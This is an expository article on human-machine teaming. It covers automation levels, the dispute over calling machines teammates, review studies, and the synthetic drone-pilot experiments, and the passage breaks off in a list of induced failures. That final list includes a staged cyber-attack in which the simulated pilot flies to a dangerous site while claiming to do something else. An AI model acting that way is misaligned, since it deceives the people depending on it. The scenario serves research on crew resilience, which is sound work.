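# Human-machine teaming: tool, assistant and teammate roles, and who decides and who answers in each

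## The three roles, authority and accountability

Human-machine teaming is a design approach that treats a machine and the people around it as one unit and plans the work of both together. A human-machine team, sometimes called a human-AI team or human-autonomy team, is one or more people and one or more machines that work interdependently towards a shared goal. Interdependence is the degree to which one party's work depends on another's.

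Designers can give the machine one of three roles. A tool performs a bounded function, and the person operating it decides when and how to use it. An assistant offers information, options or recommendations, and a person makes the decision. A teammate has its own part of a shared task and has to coordinate with the others who depend on that part. People disagree about whether any machine qualifies as a teammate.

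A hospital alarm for sepsis could fill any of these roles. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it can worsen within hours. In a hypothetical ward, software calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from temperature, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results. The tool version does nothing until a doctor who is worried about a patient opens the record and presses a button to see the score. The assistant version recalculates every patient's score each hour and, when a score passes a threshold, recommends an antibiotic and fluids, which the doctor can accept or decline. The teammate version orders a blood test on its own, puts the blood draw ahead of the other work on a nurse's task list, and uses the result to update its advice to the doctor. The nurse and the software now depend on each other, because the software sets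 the order of her work and needs her to draw the blood.

All three versions may use the same formula to calculate the score. A hospital could even use a cruder formula in the teammate version than in the tool version. The role describes how people have arranged the work, so nobody can infer it from how sophisticated the software is.

### Who decides, who explains, who pays

Authority is the power to make a decision or take an action, or to stop or change one. Different parties can hold these powers. On the ward, the software may order a blood test while the doctor keeps the power to cancel it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a hospital review board. Causal responsibility is a matter of fact and belongs to whoever or whatever contributed to the outcome. Liability is accountability that the law enforces through damages,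 fines or punishment.

People usually call all of these "responsibility", which does little harm in the tool version, where the doctor asks for the score, chooses the treatment and answers for the choice. In the teammate version, they fall to different parties. Suppose a technician has set up the link to the laboratory wrongly, so one patient's alarming result never reaches the software. The software gives him a low score and puts him at the bottom of the nurse's list, and he deteriorates before she gets to him. The software had authority over the list because it issued it, and so did the senior nurse on the shift, who could have rearranged it. The main cause was the technician's mistake. The review board summons the doctor on duty, because the patient was hers, and she has to justify a list she never saw. When the family sues, the hospital pays.

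In that story the software has authority and helps cause the outcome, but it has no accountability or liability, since no board can discipline a program. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report written largely with military systems in mind, says researchers generally accept that a person should be in charge of the team. This is partly because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and partly because they work better when the job keeps them engaged.

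The assistant version may be less safe in this respect than it looks. The doctor formally makes every decision, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Suppose the message recommends treatment for sepsis, but the chart shows that the fever began during a blood transfusion, which points to another explanation. A tired doctor may accept the recommendation anyway. The software would then have strongly influenced a decision over which she had full authority. Complacency is a related problem. After months of sound recommendations, she may stop opening the chart. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* described the new jobs that automation was creating as ones with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

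### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for how much a machine does came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might share control of remotely operated vehicles and their mechanical arms. Engineers could not yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work, so Sheridan and Verplank proposed intermediate levels of automation on a scale from the person doing everything to the machine acting alone. Their table filled three pages, and most later authors use a short list adapted from it. That list appears here, with an antibiotic order on the invented ward as the example.

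| Level | What the computer does | The antibiotic order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The doctor diagnoses and prescribes unaided |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every suitable drug |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three drugs |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen names one drug |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The order goes to the pharmacy when the doctor presses "approve" |
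| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The order goes after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The order goes at once and the doctor gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The order goes at once and the doctor finds out if she looks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The doctor gets a message only in cases that the software selects |
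| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The order goes and the doctor has no part in it |

For authority, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. If the doctor falls asleep, the patient gets no antibiotic at level 5 but does get it at level 6, where her silence counts as consent instead of refusal. Who decides at level 5 is also open to interpretation. MITRE, an American research organisation, has a simpler five-step scheme with a consent-based mode, in which the person concurs but the system "decides and acts". On that reading, a doctor who presses "approve" agrees to the system's decision but doesn't make it herself.

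Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same power to act and differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so the scale mixes who decides with who knows. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) make a broader version of this criticism in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Sheridan and Verplank's original table divided each level into functions, such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. It also had arrows between the person's functions and the computer's. The short list left out the arrows and kept only the computer's functions.

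The short list also changed level 6, from the computer informing the person "in plenty of time to stop it" to the person having a restricted time to veto. A doctor with an hour to veto and a doctor with ten seconds would both count as level 6 on the short list, though only the first would have time to look at the patient. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original wording implies a stop function, which is missing from the original's list of functions.

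They also doubt that each higher level always gives the machine more power. Offering options ranks below selecting one, but if the software filters the options and the doctor has no other way of finding out what they are, a list of three drugs may constrain the decision as much as a single recommendation. Another objection is that Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied them to whole systems. Treating one patient for sepsis takes dozens of steps, so calling the alarm "a level 6 system" means little until someone names the step. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously readers had taken the levels.

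The National Academies cite replies by the researchers Kaber and Endsley, who still defend the scale. They argue that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, let experimenters measure how automation affects workload and attention, and describe choices that a designer has to make anyway. They also point out that a level can change while the system runs, which raises the question of who has the authority to change it. In adaptive automation the system sets the level, as when the ward's software moves from suggesting drugs to ordering them after midnight. In adaptable automation the operator sets it. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the committee summarises, found that studies comparing the two generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference, though the research base was limited. However, an operator in trouble may be too busy to change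 the level.

### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The paper's premise is that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so which functions are automated matters as much as the amount of automation.

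A rough scoring of the sepsis alarm looks like this:

| Function | Tool | Assistant | Teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: fetches stored readings on request | High: reads every record each hour | High: also obtains new blood results |
| Analysing it | High: computes the score | High: computes the score | High: computes the score |
| Choosing | None | Medium: recommends one treatment | High for tests and the nurse's task order, medium for treatment |
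| Acting | None | None: the doctor enters the order | High for placing the test order, none for drawing the blood |

The analysis row, where most of the software's sophistication lies, is the same for all three roles. The roles differ mainly in the rows for choosing and acting, which determine who has authority. Blood tests are awkward to score because they acquire information, but ordering one is also an action that puts a needle in the patient's arm and takes ten minutes of the nurse's time. A designer who thinks of tests as mere data collection might let the software order them without noticing that this gives it authority over staff.

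Where automation goes in this sequence affects how well people can supervise it. Drawing on experiments with simulated tasks, the National Academies conclude that machines that help people gather and understand information are the least likely to leave them "out of the loop", meaning too poorly informed about the situation to step in when something goes wrong. Machines that take over a whole function, from data gathering to action, are the most likely to do so. The committee also cites the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results when all is well but makes failures worse because people have come to depend on it. Intermediate levels of automation helped people stay aware of the situation, but generally not enough to remove the problem. If these laboratory results carry over to the ward, the teammate version is harder to supervise than the assistant version, even though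 both use the same formula.

Johnson and colleagues argue that the four functions still leave out how the parties depend on each other. The older scheme assumes that a human supervisor starts the activity and watches over it. On the ward, the teammate version of the software starts the nurse's activity and can't finish its own part until she has done hers. She needs things from it that appear on neither scale, such as a reason for the test or a warning that a second draw is likely within the hour. Johnson and colleagues call this optional help soft interdependence, and suspect that it separates great teams from good ones.

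### What makes a team

The National Academies also centre their definition of a team on interdependence. The members depend on one another, each has their own roles and responsibilities, and they come together to address a particular goal. An AI system can be a member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently, which requires some autonomy in how it carries out its part.

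A soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the National Academies' definition does not count these as team members because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding. People who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. By this definition, the tool version of the sepsis alarm is not a team member. The assistant version is borderline because the doctor relies on its messages but it needs little from her. The teammate version meets the definition in principle, but the committee conceded in 2022 that the AI systems of the day fell substantially short of what an effective teammate has to do.

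A designer who writes "teammate" in a specification leaves open the question of who has authority. The committee holds that a machine can be called a teammate without resembling a person and without people losing control of it. It compares such machines to the dogs in a search-and-rescue team, which do work that nobody else can do but have no say over the mission. Similarly, in an aircraft crew, one member may fly and another navigate while the pilot makes the final decisions.

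The idea of a machine teammate predates any machine that could fill the role. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) compared the coming partnership of people and computers to that of the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food. In 1957 Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted a machine that would take over this work and respond fast enough for a person to think with it as with a "colleague whose competence supplements your own".

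Two years later, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, took a different starting point in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He looked for ways technology could give "direct aid to an individual" who was trying to understand a complex situation and solve problems in it. He treated the person, language, equipment, working methods and training as one system, to be developed together. In his system, the computer is part of the equipment and extends what the person can do.

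Tong's *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces today's argument over tools and teammates back to these two texts, but it overstates the computer's role when it calls Licklider's partnership "co-equal". Licklider had people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, at least in the early years, and he wrote that in diagnosis the computer would accept a "clearly secondary status". He also saw the opposite danger in large control systems where people were left with whatever engineers had failed to automate, and were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

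### Four questions

A role name, then, only partly specifies who holds power over a decision, and a formal power may be of little use in practice. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies report, listed what a person needs for meaningful control over an AI system: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and alter its behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. A cancel button on the ward's screen lets the doctor affect the order. But if the order goes out in thirty seconds while she is with another patient, she has no time to use the button, and if the screen shows only a score, she has no grounds for using it.

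Four questions bring these matters into the open, and anyone can put them to a drone crew, a mammography clinic or a bank as easily as to a hospital ward:

1. Who issues the decision? For the blood test in the teammate version, the software does. For the antibiotic, the doctor still does.
2. Who can stop or change it, and in how much time? The doctor can cancel the test until the nurse draws the blood, which may be an hour on a busy night and two minutes on a quiet one.
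3. What can each party see of the other's work? The nurse sees a task and a deadline, but perhaps not the score behind them. The software has the laboratory result, but no record that the nurse found the patient confused and sweating, unless she types it in.
4. Who answered for the outcome, and to whom? On the invented ward it was the doctor, to the review board, and the hospital, to a court. In a real case the answer has to come from what happened after something went wrong, because a policy that names a responsible person does not show that anyone ever called that person to account.

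## Whether a machine can be a teammate

Anyone can ask these four questions about a machine without first deciding whether it is a teammate. Researchers have still argued about the word "teammate" for more than twenty years, because it affects what designers try to build and, according to its critics, whom people blame when a machine goes wrong.

### Four requirements for a team player

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) named four requirements a machine would have to meet before people could work alongside it: an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground. All four concern how the parties behave towards each other during the work, so a machine could in principle meet them without resembling a person, though everyday machines often fail to.

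The agreement, which the paper calls the Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. Each party commits to the joint goal, gives up some of its own short-term aims when that goal requires it, and warns the others if it can't do its part. A warehouse robot that carries goods to a packer might run low on battery and drive to the charger with half an order on board, leaving her waiting because it sends no message. A human colleague who did this would soon draw a complaint, but the robot was following a rule about its battery and had never made a commitment to her.

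Mutual predictability means that each party can anticipate the other well enough to plan its own work. A phone keyboard that learns from its user gets better at predicting her next word, but its suggestions keep moving around, so she can't predict which word will be in the middle and has to look before tapping it. Klein and colleagues warned that the more a machine adapts to people, the harder people may find it to predict.

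Mutual directability is the ability of each party to redirect the other as conditions and priorities change. An airline's telephone menu directs the caller, but the caller can't redirect the menu, so someone whose connecting flight leaves in twenty minutes still has to listen to the baggage options.

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and know they share. It lets them communicate briefly, but it needs frequent repair. Suppose a satellite navigator with last year's map directs a driver to a bridge that has since closed. She sees the barrier and turns back, but the navigator keeps directing her to the bridge. A passenger with an old paper map could make the same mistake, but he would see the barrier and not repeat it.

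Bradshaw was also one of the critics of the ten-level scale. The same concerns shaped interdependence analysis, a method for working out in advance what each party needs from the other.

### Objections

Groom and Nass (2007), in *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, applied a stricter standard. They compared robots with research findings on good human teammates and concluded that robots lacked humanlike mental models and a sense of self. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a task works, what their colleagues know and what those colleagues will probably do next. A nurse helping a colleague lift a patient uses one when she shifts her grip before being asked. The sense of self matters because teammates sometimes put the group's interests before their own, and a robot has no interests of its own to set aside. Groom and Nass expected people to distrust robots and reject them from human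 teams, so they suggested looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, objects more bluntly in *Can AI Make the Team*, an article in Communications of the ACM. He thinks calling AI a "partner" is a mistake because it anthropomorphises the technology. People have to consider a human partner's feelings, he argues, whereas with a machine only the answers matter, so he would call AI a powerful tool. In the same article, Karen Panetta, a dean at Tufts University, calls partnering with AI "essential", but she wouldn't let it make decisions without people in the loop. The two disagree about the word but might well use AI in the same way.

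In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues against the team metaphor. He wants designers to build "supertools", which automate a lot but stay under human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can change the settings. On the ten-level scale, more automation leaves less for the person to do, but Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a lot of both. He also thinks that copying human teamwork distracts designers from what computers do unusually well, such as searching huge databases.

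His other argument is that a machine can't be held responsible for anything, so the people who build, buy and operate it have to be. He thinks calling machines teammates blurs this, because it encourages everyone to treat a failure as something the machine did. Tong regards the choice between Engelbart's approach and Licklider's as architectural. Engelbart's led to graphical interfaces and programming environments, which a person works inside, and later to the supertool. Licklider's led to conversational agents, along with unsettled questions about trust and accountability.

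### Search dogs and handlers

In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) asked an online group of specialists in human-AI-robot teaming whether a machine can be a teammate. His own answer depended on what the machine could do. He considered automation a tool if it needs human supervision. A system is autonomous if it makes its own decisions within some domain and can respond to new problems. If it can also coordinate with others, people can begin to see it as a teammate.

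McCarthy noted that defenders of machine teammates often point to search-and-rescue teams of people and dogs, a comparison the National Academies also use. It is a good reply to Groom and Nass, because a search dog does fairly well on the four requirements in the 2004 paper without having a humanlike picture of the search plan. The dog barks when it finds someone, comes back when its handler calls, and behaves consistently enough for the handler to plan around it. Nancy Cooke, a professor at Arizona State University, went further in her answer to McCarthy, quoting an article of hers that suggests thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. Like the National Academies, she doesn't think calling a machine a teammate puts it in control.

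*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) applies the idea of an animal handler to people who use opaque and possibly unpredictable AI, particularly in the military. It argues that people can't responsibly think of such systems as "simply machines", but that treating them as extensions of the user is also misleading, because people trust an extension of themselves differently from another agent. The comparison is meant to show that people can shape the system's behaviour but have to keep watching it because it may act independently. The comparison has limits, because a handler may spend years with the same dog, while an AI system can be replaced overnight with a version trained on different data.

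Others in the 2023 discussion objected to the word "tool". Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University, called it dangerous because it hides how these systems affect the thinking of the people around them. A hammer doesn't affect what a carpenter believes about the wall, but a machine that takes in data and presents a conclusion can affect what its users believe, and Rayo argued that such a machine needs a different kind of design. He prefers to start from the joint activity and ask how people and machines together will detect a problem, make sense of it and respond. He takes his minimum requirements from the research on team players and adds that people should be able to observe what the machine is doing.

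### Capacities, design and blame

These arguments are partly about different things. Groom and Nass were writing about machines' capacities, and such arguments can go out of date. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), for instance, describes a hypothetical maintenance system that joins the staff meeting, justifies its warning about a machine, proposes repairs and discusses the options. Language models that can hold a conversation make such a system more plausible than it would have been in 2007. But the staff would still have to negotiate whether the system may set the repair date and choose the repair team. Even if it could do both well, they might refuse, and the final decision would stay with people.

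Klein and colleagues' requirements are mostly about design. The warehouse robot could send a message before it leaves, the keyboard could keep its suggestions in a fixed order, and the phone menu could let callers reach a person. None of these changes requires a more intelligent machine. The navigator is harder to fix because it would need either a camera that recognises barriers or a much cheaper button for reporting a closed road.

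Cooke and Shneiderman also differ mainly over design, because both would keep people in charge. Cooke thinks research on how human teams form, train and perform can help designers build machines that work well with people, while Shneiderman thinks human teamwork is the wrong thing to copy. Christopher Miller, a scientist at a technology firm who joined the 2023 discussion, took Cooke's side on practical grounds, arguing that people regularly treat machines as teammates whatever the designers intended. Stephanie Tulk Jesso, an engineer at Binghamton University, feared that adding humanlike agents to a team could encourage people to treat their human colleagues unfairly or rudely.

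The comparison with search dogs shows that a useful team member can lack human abilities, but it doesn't undermine Shneiderman's point about responsibility, because people still answer for what the dog does, such as biting a survivor. But the word "teammate" can't by itself change who is legally or professionally responsible. If the hospital called its sepsis alarm a teammate, the review board would still question the doctor. Shneiderman's argument therefore depends on the word changing how people behave, for instance by making a doctor less careful or a manager less willing to accept fault. Miller observed that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame a computer or robot that does something harmful. He attributed this to the machine's complexity and independence, which don't depend on what it is called. Researchers have run experiments to test whether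 the name has an effect of its own.

### Degrees of teammate, and a sidekick

*Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* is a set of essays on this dispute, prompted by recent successes in AI. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published them online in June 2025 and in its June 2026 issue. The word "more" in the title implies that the role is a matter of degree, and "make" implies that designers choose it. Someone could therefore accept the title's question while denying that any machine is, or ever will be, a full teammate.

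Joseph Lyons similarly said in McCarthy's discussion that machines can be teammates, though of a different sort from people, and that many of today's machines are tools that are sometimes "teammate-like". Wynne and Lyons had defined teammate-likeness in 2018 as the extent to which a person perceives a machine as a teammate rather than a mere instrument. The qualities they had in mind included benevolence, communication and interdependence. Under this definition, the role depends partly on the person, so the same alarm could be a teammate to one nurse and a tool to another. That may be useful for studying trust, but it is awkward for establishing who had authority, because the nurses' impressions don't change what the software can order.

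Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University doubted that the labels "tool" and "teammate" help at all. He cares instead whether people accurately understand what the machine can do "for them and to them", and whether it shows them its plans, assumptions and reasoning. *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* reports that researchers still don't agree on how to distinguish AI roles within a work group. They tend to associate a teammate with taking the initiative and building relationships, and a tool with following instructions.

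In *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, Bruni and colleagues propose a third option, the sidekick of popular fiction, who does some of the work and also helps the hero do the rest. They accept that the debate has suggested new lines of research, but think it hides things that working designers need. They applied the sidekick metaphor to projects in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and report that it led to design ideas that the earlier approaches would not have produced.

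Thinking of a machine as a sidekick reminds a designer that it can perform one task and assist with another, as the sepsis software does when it orders a blood test and advises on the antibiotic. A sidekick also ranks below the hero, which suggests that the human should be in charge. The metaphor is much less help with particular decisions. In missile defence, for example, a designer would still need to specify whether the machine may fire and how many seconds the operator has to stop it.

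### Five kinds of team in the laboratory

These disputes would matter less if experimenters agreed on what "teammate" means. To check whether they do, Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, collected papers that used the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords. They excluded 111 papers that used the phrase only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, and gave no further information about the arrangement. Further screening left 53 papers, which reported 54 experiments.

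They sorted the experiments by four criteria from psychological research on human teams:

- Interdependence is pooled if each member contributes separately, sequential if one has to act before another can, reciprocal if two members go back and forth, and intensive if everyone works together at once.
- Roles are functional if the members couldn't swap jobs, and divisional if each could do any part of the work.
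- Leadership may belong to an outside manager, to one designated member, to several members in turn, or to several at the same time.
- Communication may pass through a central member, up and down a chain of command, or freely among everyone, in a pattern called a star.

Five combinations covered 41 of the 53 papers.

| Type | Experiments | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication |
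|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | Sequential | Functional | One member | Chain |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | Functional | Shared | Star |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Functional | One member | Chain |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Divisional | Shared | Star |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Divisional | Shared | Star |

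In a typical AI-assistant experiment, the software suggests a label for a photograph, such as a breed of dog, and the person, who could do the whole job alone, makes the final choice. In ad hoc dependency, several members with different jobs work at once, as when one person and five to seven AI players fight a space battle in which only the AI players can capture planets. In forced dependency, neither member can finish alone. In one experiment based on the cooking game *Overcooked*, the person and the AI each had access to only part of the cooking process.

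"Equanimity" here means that the members do the same job on equal terms. For example, a pair may play *Rocket League*, a video game of football played with cars, and pass the ball to each other. In a group example, three or four people and an AI each answered a quiz question and then agreed on a joint answer.

In the largest type, the machine has very little authority. Across all the experiments, the AI advised others in 32 and managed others in two, while people managed others in 20 and advised in four. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the AI in the assistant experiments is more than a tool. They also note that common definitions require each member to have unique capabilities, which the two equanimity types lack. Requiring both unique capabilities and a machine that people see as a teammate would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments. These include the *Rocket League* pairs, even though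 they pass, shoot and share the lead much as human teammates do. That seems to me a problem with the definition at least as much as with the experiments.

The counts are approximate because one author did all the coding and the search would have missed papers that used only the term "human-autonomy teams", as some older research does. The smallest type includes only three experiments. Even so, findings about sharing leadership in a video game probably won't apply to software that suggests labels to someone who always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli ask researchers to report the team's members, their goal and jobs, and where the team stands on each criterion, so that readers can tell which kind of team it is.

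### What happens when reviewers pool the results

A loose label does the most damage in literature reviews, because they combine many experiments to reach a general conclusion. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full to see what human arrangement each had studied. They had first judged 74 of these, mostly from titles and abstracts, to be strong candidates for direct evidence about people working with AI. After the full reading, 36 of the 74 no longer qualified.

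Of the 86 papers, 27 studied one person with one AI, and 23 studied several people working together as peers. Fourteen of the first group and 20 of the second used team or collaboration terms for their outcomes. A search for "teamwork" would therefore return both kinds. In one paper, endoscopists judged videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive-care teams. Both belong in a review of medical AI, but only the intensive-care study has direct evidence of how clinicians coordinate with each other.

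Combining studies of individuals and teams can give misleading results. Suppose AI advice makes a doctor working alone ten percentage points more accurate but doesn't help a four-person team, whose members were already catching each other's mistakes. A review that gave the two studies equal weight would report a five-point gain for "human-AI teams", though neither the lone doctor nor the team improved by that amount. Results on trust are even harder to combine, because one study may measure a doctor's trust in the software, another her trust in her colleagues and a third her trust in the hospital that bought it.

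Only 20 of the 86 papers said who could see the AI's output. Most of the rest showed that people could tell an AI was present, but not whether one participant, the whole group or a supervisor saw its output. The audience matters, according to Shi and colleagues, because a private recommendation affects one person's judgment, a shared one gives a group something to discuss, and one that a manager can see may become a way of monitoring staff. Readers of most of these papers therefore can't fully tell what each party sees of the other's work.

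Shi and colleagues deliberately chose papers that covered a range of arrangements, so their figure of 14 of 27 isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also identified team terms with a keyword rule, which doesn't distinguish papers that measured teamwork from papers that only mentioned it. The categories are also difficult to apply. Two pairs of coders agreed on the human arrangement in 9 of 16 and 7 of 15 of the cases that could be compared, before a lead researcher settled the differences.

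Using AI to sort the papers didn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the titles of all 86 papers, the available abstracts, and in some runs their own screening notes. Four runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, but in 20 of those their answer differed from the one the researchers reached after reading the full text. The models were also worse at spotting teams of several people than pairs of one person and one AI.

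Shi and colleagues want reviewers to check five things before they pool two results: who can accept, reject or override the AI's output, who has which expertise, how long the working relationship lasts, who sees the output and the human responses, and what consequences the study involved. Pooling makes sense only if the human relationships are comparable and the outcomes concern the same level, such as an individual or a whole team. A study that makes a claim about accountability has to identify who can use the log of the AI's output to question, correct or sanction a decision, because a log alone isn't enough to support the claim.

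## A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

The synthetic teammate project, a long series of experiments, recorded most of what Shi and colleagues want reviewers to check. The US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote software that could act as the pilot in a simulated three-member drone crew. Nancy Cooke, who compares machine teammates to members of another species, led the group that tested it with people at a laboratory in Mesa, Arizona. The software worked with a human navigator and a human photographer, who did not supervise it but needed it to finish any job.

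### Three seats and one photograph

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a task in which a crew had 40 minutes to take as many good photographs of ground targets as it could. Most missions had 11 or 12 targets, which left about three and a half minutes for each, including the flight there. The navigator planned the route and knew the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint, a named point on the map. The pilot controlled heading, speed and altitude. The photographer set the camera and knew how high and fast the aircraft should fly for each picture.

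For every target, the three had to exchange information in the same order. The navigator told the pilot about the next waypoint. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on an altitude and speed that suited the camera and stayed within the navigator's limits. After taking the picture, the photographer told the other two whether it was good. If the navigator's message came late, the pilot didn't know where to fly next, and if the photographer forgot the last message, the aircraft could linger over a target the crew had already photographed.

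All of this went through typed messages. Earlier crews had talked over an intercom, but the software handled text better than speech, and military command posts were using more text anyway. To measure the effect of the change, Cooke and colleagues compared ten all-human crews that typed with ten that talked. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. The talking crews scored higher in every mission, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

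### Software that needed full sentences

The Air Force researchers built the pilot in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. Psychologists had mostly used ACT-R for small models of one person's thinking. The pilot had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. One component interpreted incoming messages, another composed replies, a third flew the aircraft, and a fourth kept track of the situation for the other three.

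The synthetic pilot coped with some misspellings and bad grammar, but it couldn't follow all the ways people type. The researchers wanted to move on to questions about teamwork, so they gave the human crew members a template. The navigator had to state in full sentences that the next waypoint was, say, TKE, that it was a target, and that the airspeed there had to stay between 50 and 200. The researchers warned that the pilot probably wouldn't recognise "haere", typed in haste for the waypoint H-area, because it looks like "here". They also asked the navigator to put everything about a waypoint into one message. Otherwise the photographer's request to climb above 3,000 feet for the current target might arrive halfway through the description of the next one, and the pilot might apply it to the wrong waypoint.

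The people had therefore adapted a good deal before the first mission began. The pilot seemed to fly well at that stage. In 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two seats, it averaged 889 points out of 1,000. Each run starts with 1,000 points and loses some for alarms, warnings and leaving the planned route.

### Thirty crews

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports the main experiment, which compared three kinds of crew over five missions each. In ten crews, the pilot was software. In another ten, the pilot was a person as new to the task as the navigator and photographer. In the last ten, an experimenter flew as an expert pilot and followed a script, asking the others for information when the crew needed it. The averages below come from the fuller account of the experiment by Cooke and colleagues.

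| Measure | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates given | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese and colleagues concluded that crews with the software pilot performed as well at the mission level as the novice human crews. They based this on finding no reliable difference, but with ten crews of each kind they could easily have missed a moderate one in either direction. The novices were also an easy standard to match, since their mission scores didn't improve significantly over the five missions.

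The pilot's own score is more worrying. The software had averaged 889 when its partners were programs, but it averaged 608 with people. That was well below the novices' average, and its scores were about three times as spread out. This was partly because it stopped interacting altogether in four missions, although the people were sending it timely and well-formed messages. The researchers filled in those missing mission scores with statistical estimates. The software's flying score also fell between the first mission and the fourth, while the novice pilots improved.

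The efficiency score starts at 1,000 for each target and loses one point for every second spent within range and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. A gap of 46 points between the software and novice crews could mean 46 more seconds at each target, or one more bad or missed photograph for about every four targets.

### Telling people before they ask

The best-known finding concerns how crew members "push" information by giving it unasked and "pull" it by asking. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, note that human teams whose members volunteer information generally do better, and that good teams need to ask fewer questions. In the drone simulator, all-human crews had learned with practice to volunteer more and ask less.

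Members of crews with the software pilot gave fewer status updates than the other crews and had to repeat requests more often. Questions about what others were doing fell from 14.2 to 7.4 a mission in the novice crews but stayed between five and six in the software crews. The software crews averaged 14.9 updates, more than twice their number of questions, so the averages don't quite support Cooke and colleagues' description of them as "pulling" information (asking for it) more than "pushing" it (volunteering it). It seems safer to conclude that the software crews volunteered less than the others and kept needing to ask the few questions they did.

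Demir (2019) gives a likely reason in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams*, which reviews this experiment and two others. The software could request what it needed to fly the aircraft, but it had very little representation of the other two jobs, so it had no good way to work out when the photographer would want to know the altitude. Demir also reports that crews that pushed more information tended to perform better and cope better with surprises, such as a target added mid-flight.

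That correlation doesn't prove that pushing caused the success. The expert pilot's script was mostly well-timed questions, and the crews who heard them gave the most updates and were the only ones whose mission scores improved with practice. Demir calls this entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating changes everybody else's. This is encouraging for designers, because simple software can easily ask a good question at a fixed point in the flight. But the expert also flew better than the novices, so the questions can't be the only reason its crews did better.

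Demir also found a difference in the rhythm of the messages. He recorded which members sent a message in each minute of a mission and calculated the percentage of the pattern that consisted of repeated sequences. In three example crews, the figure was 52 per cent with the software pilot, 34 per cent with a novice and 47 per cent with the expert. Much of the repetition in the software crew came from minutes when none of the three members sent a message. Demir argues that crews do badly at either extreme, because a rigid crew can't adjust to a surprise and an erratic one has no routine to adjust.

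### Failures on purpose

The later trials tested how crews handled breakdowns. In the first of them, 20 crews flew ten missions each. A trained experimenter in another room played the pilot and imitated the software's limited vocabulary, a method known as Wizard of Oz, while the other researchers introduced three kinds of trouble:

- In an automation failure, information disappeared from the pilot's or the photographer's display for a set time.
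- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed.
- In a simulated cyber-attack near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous and claimed to be doing something else.

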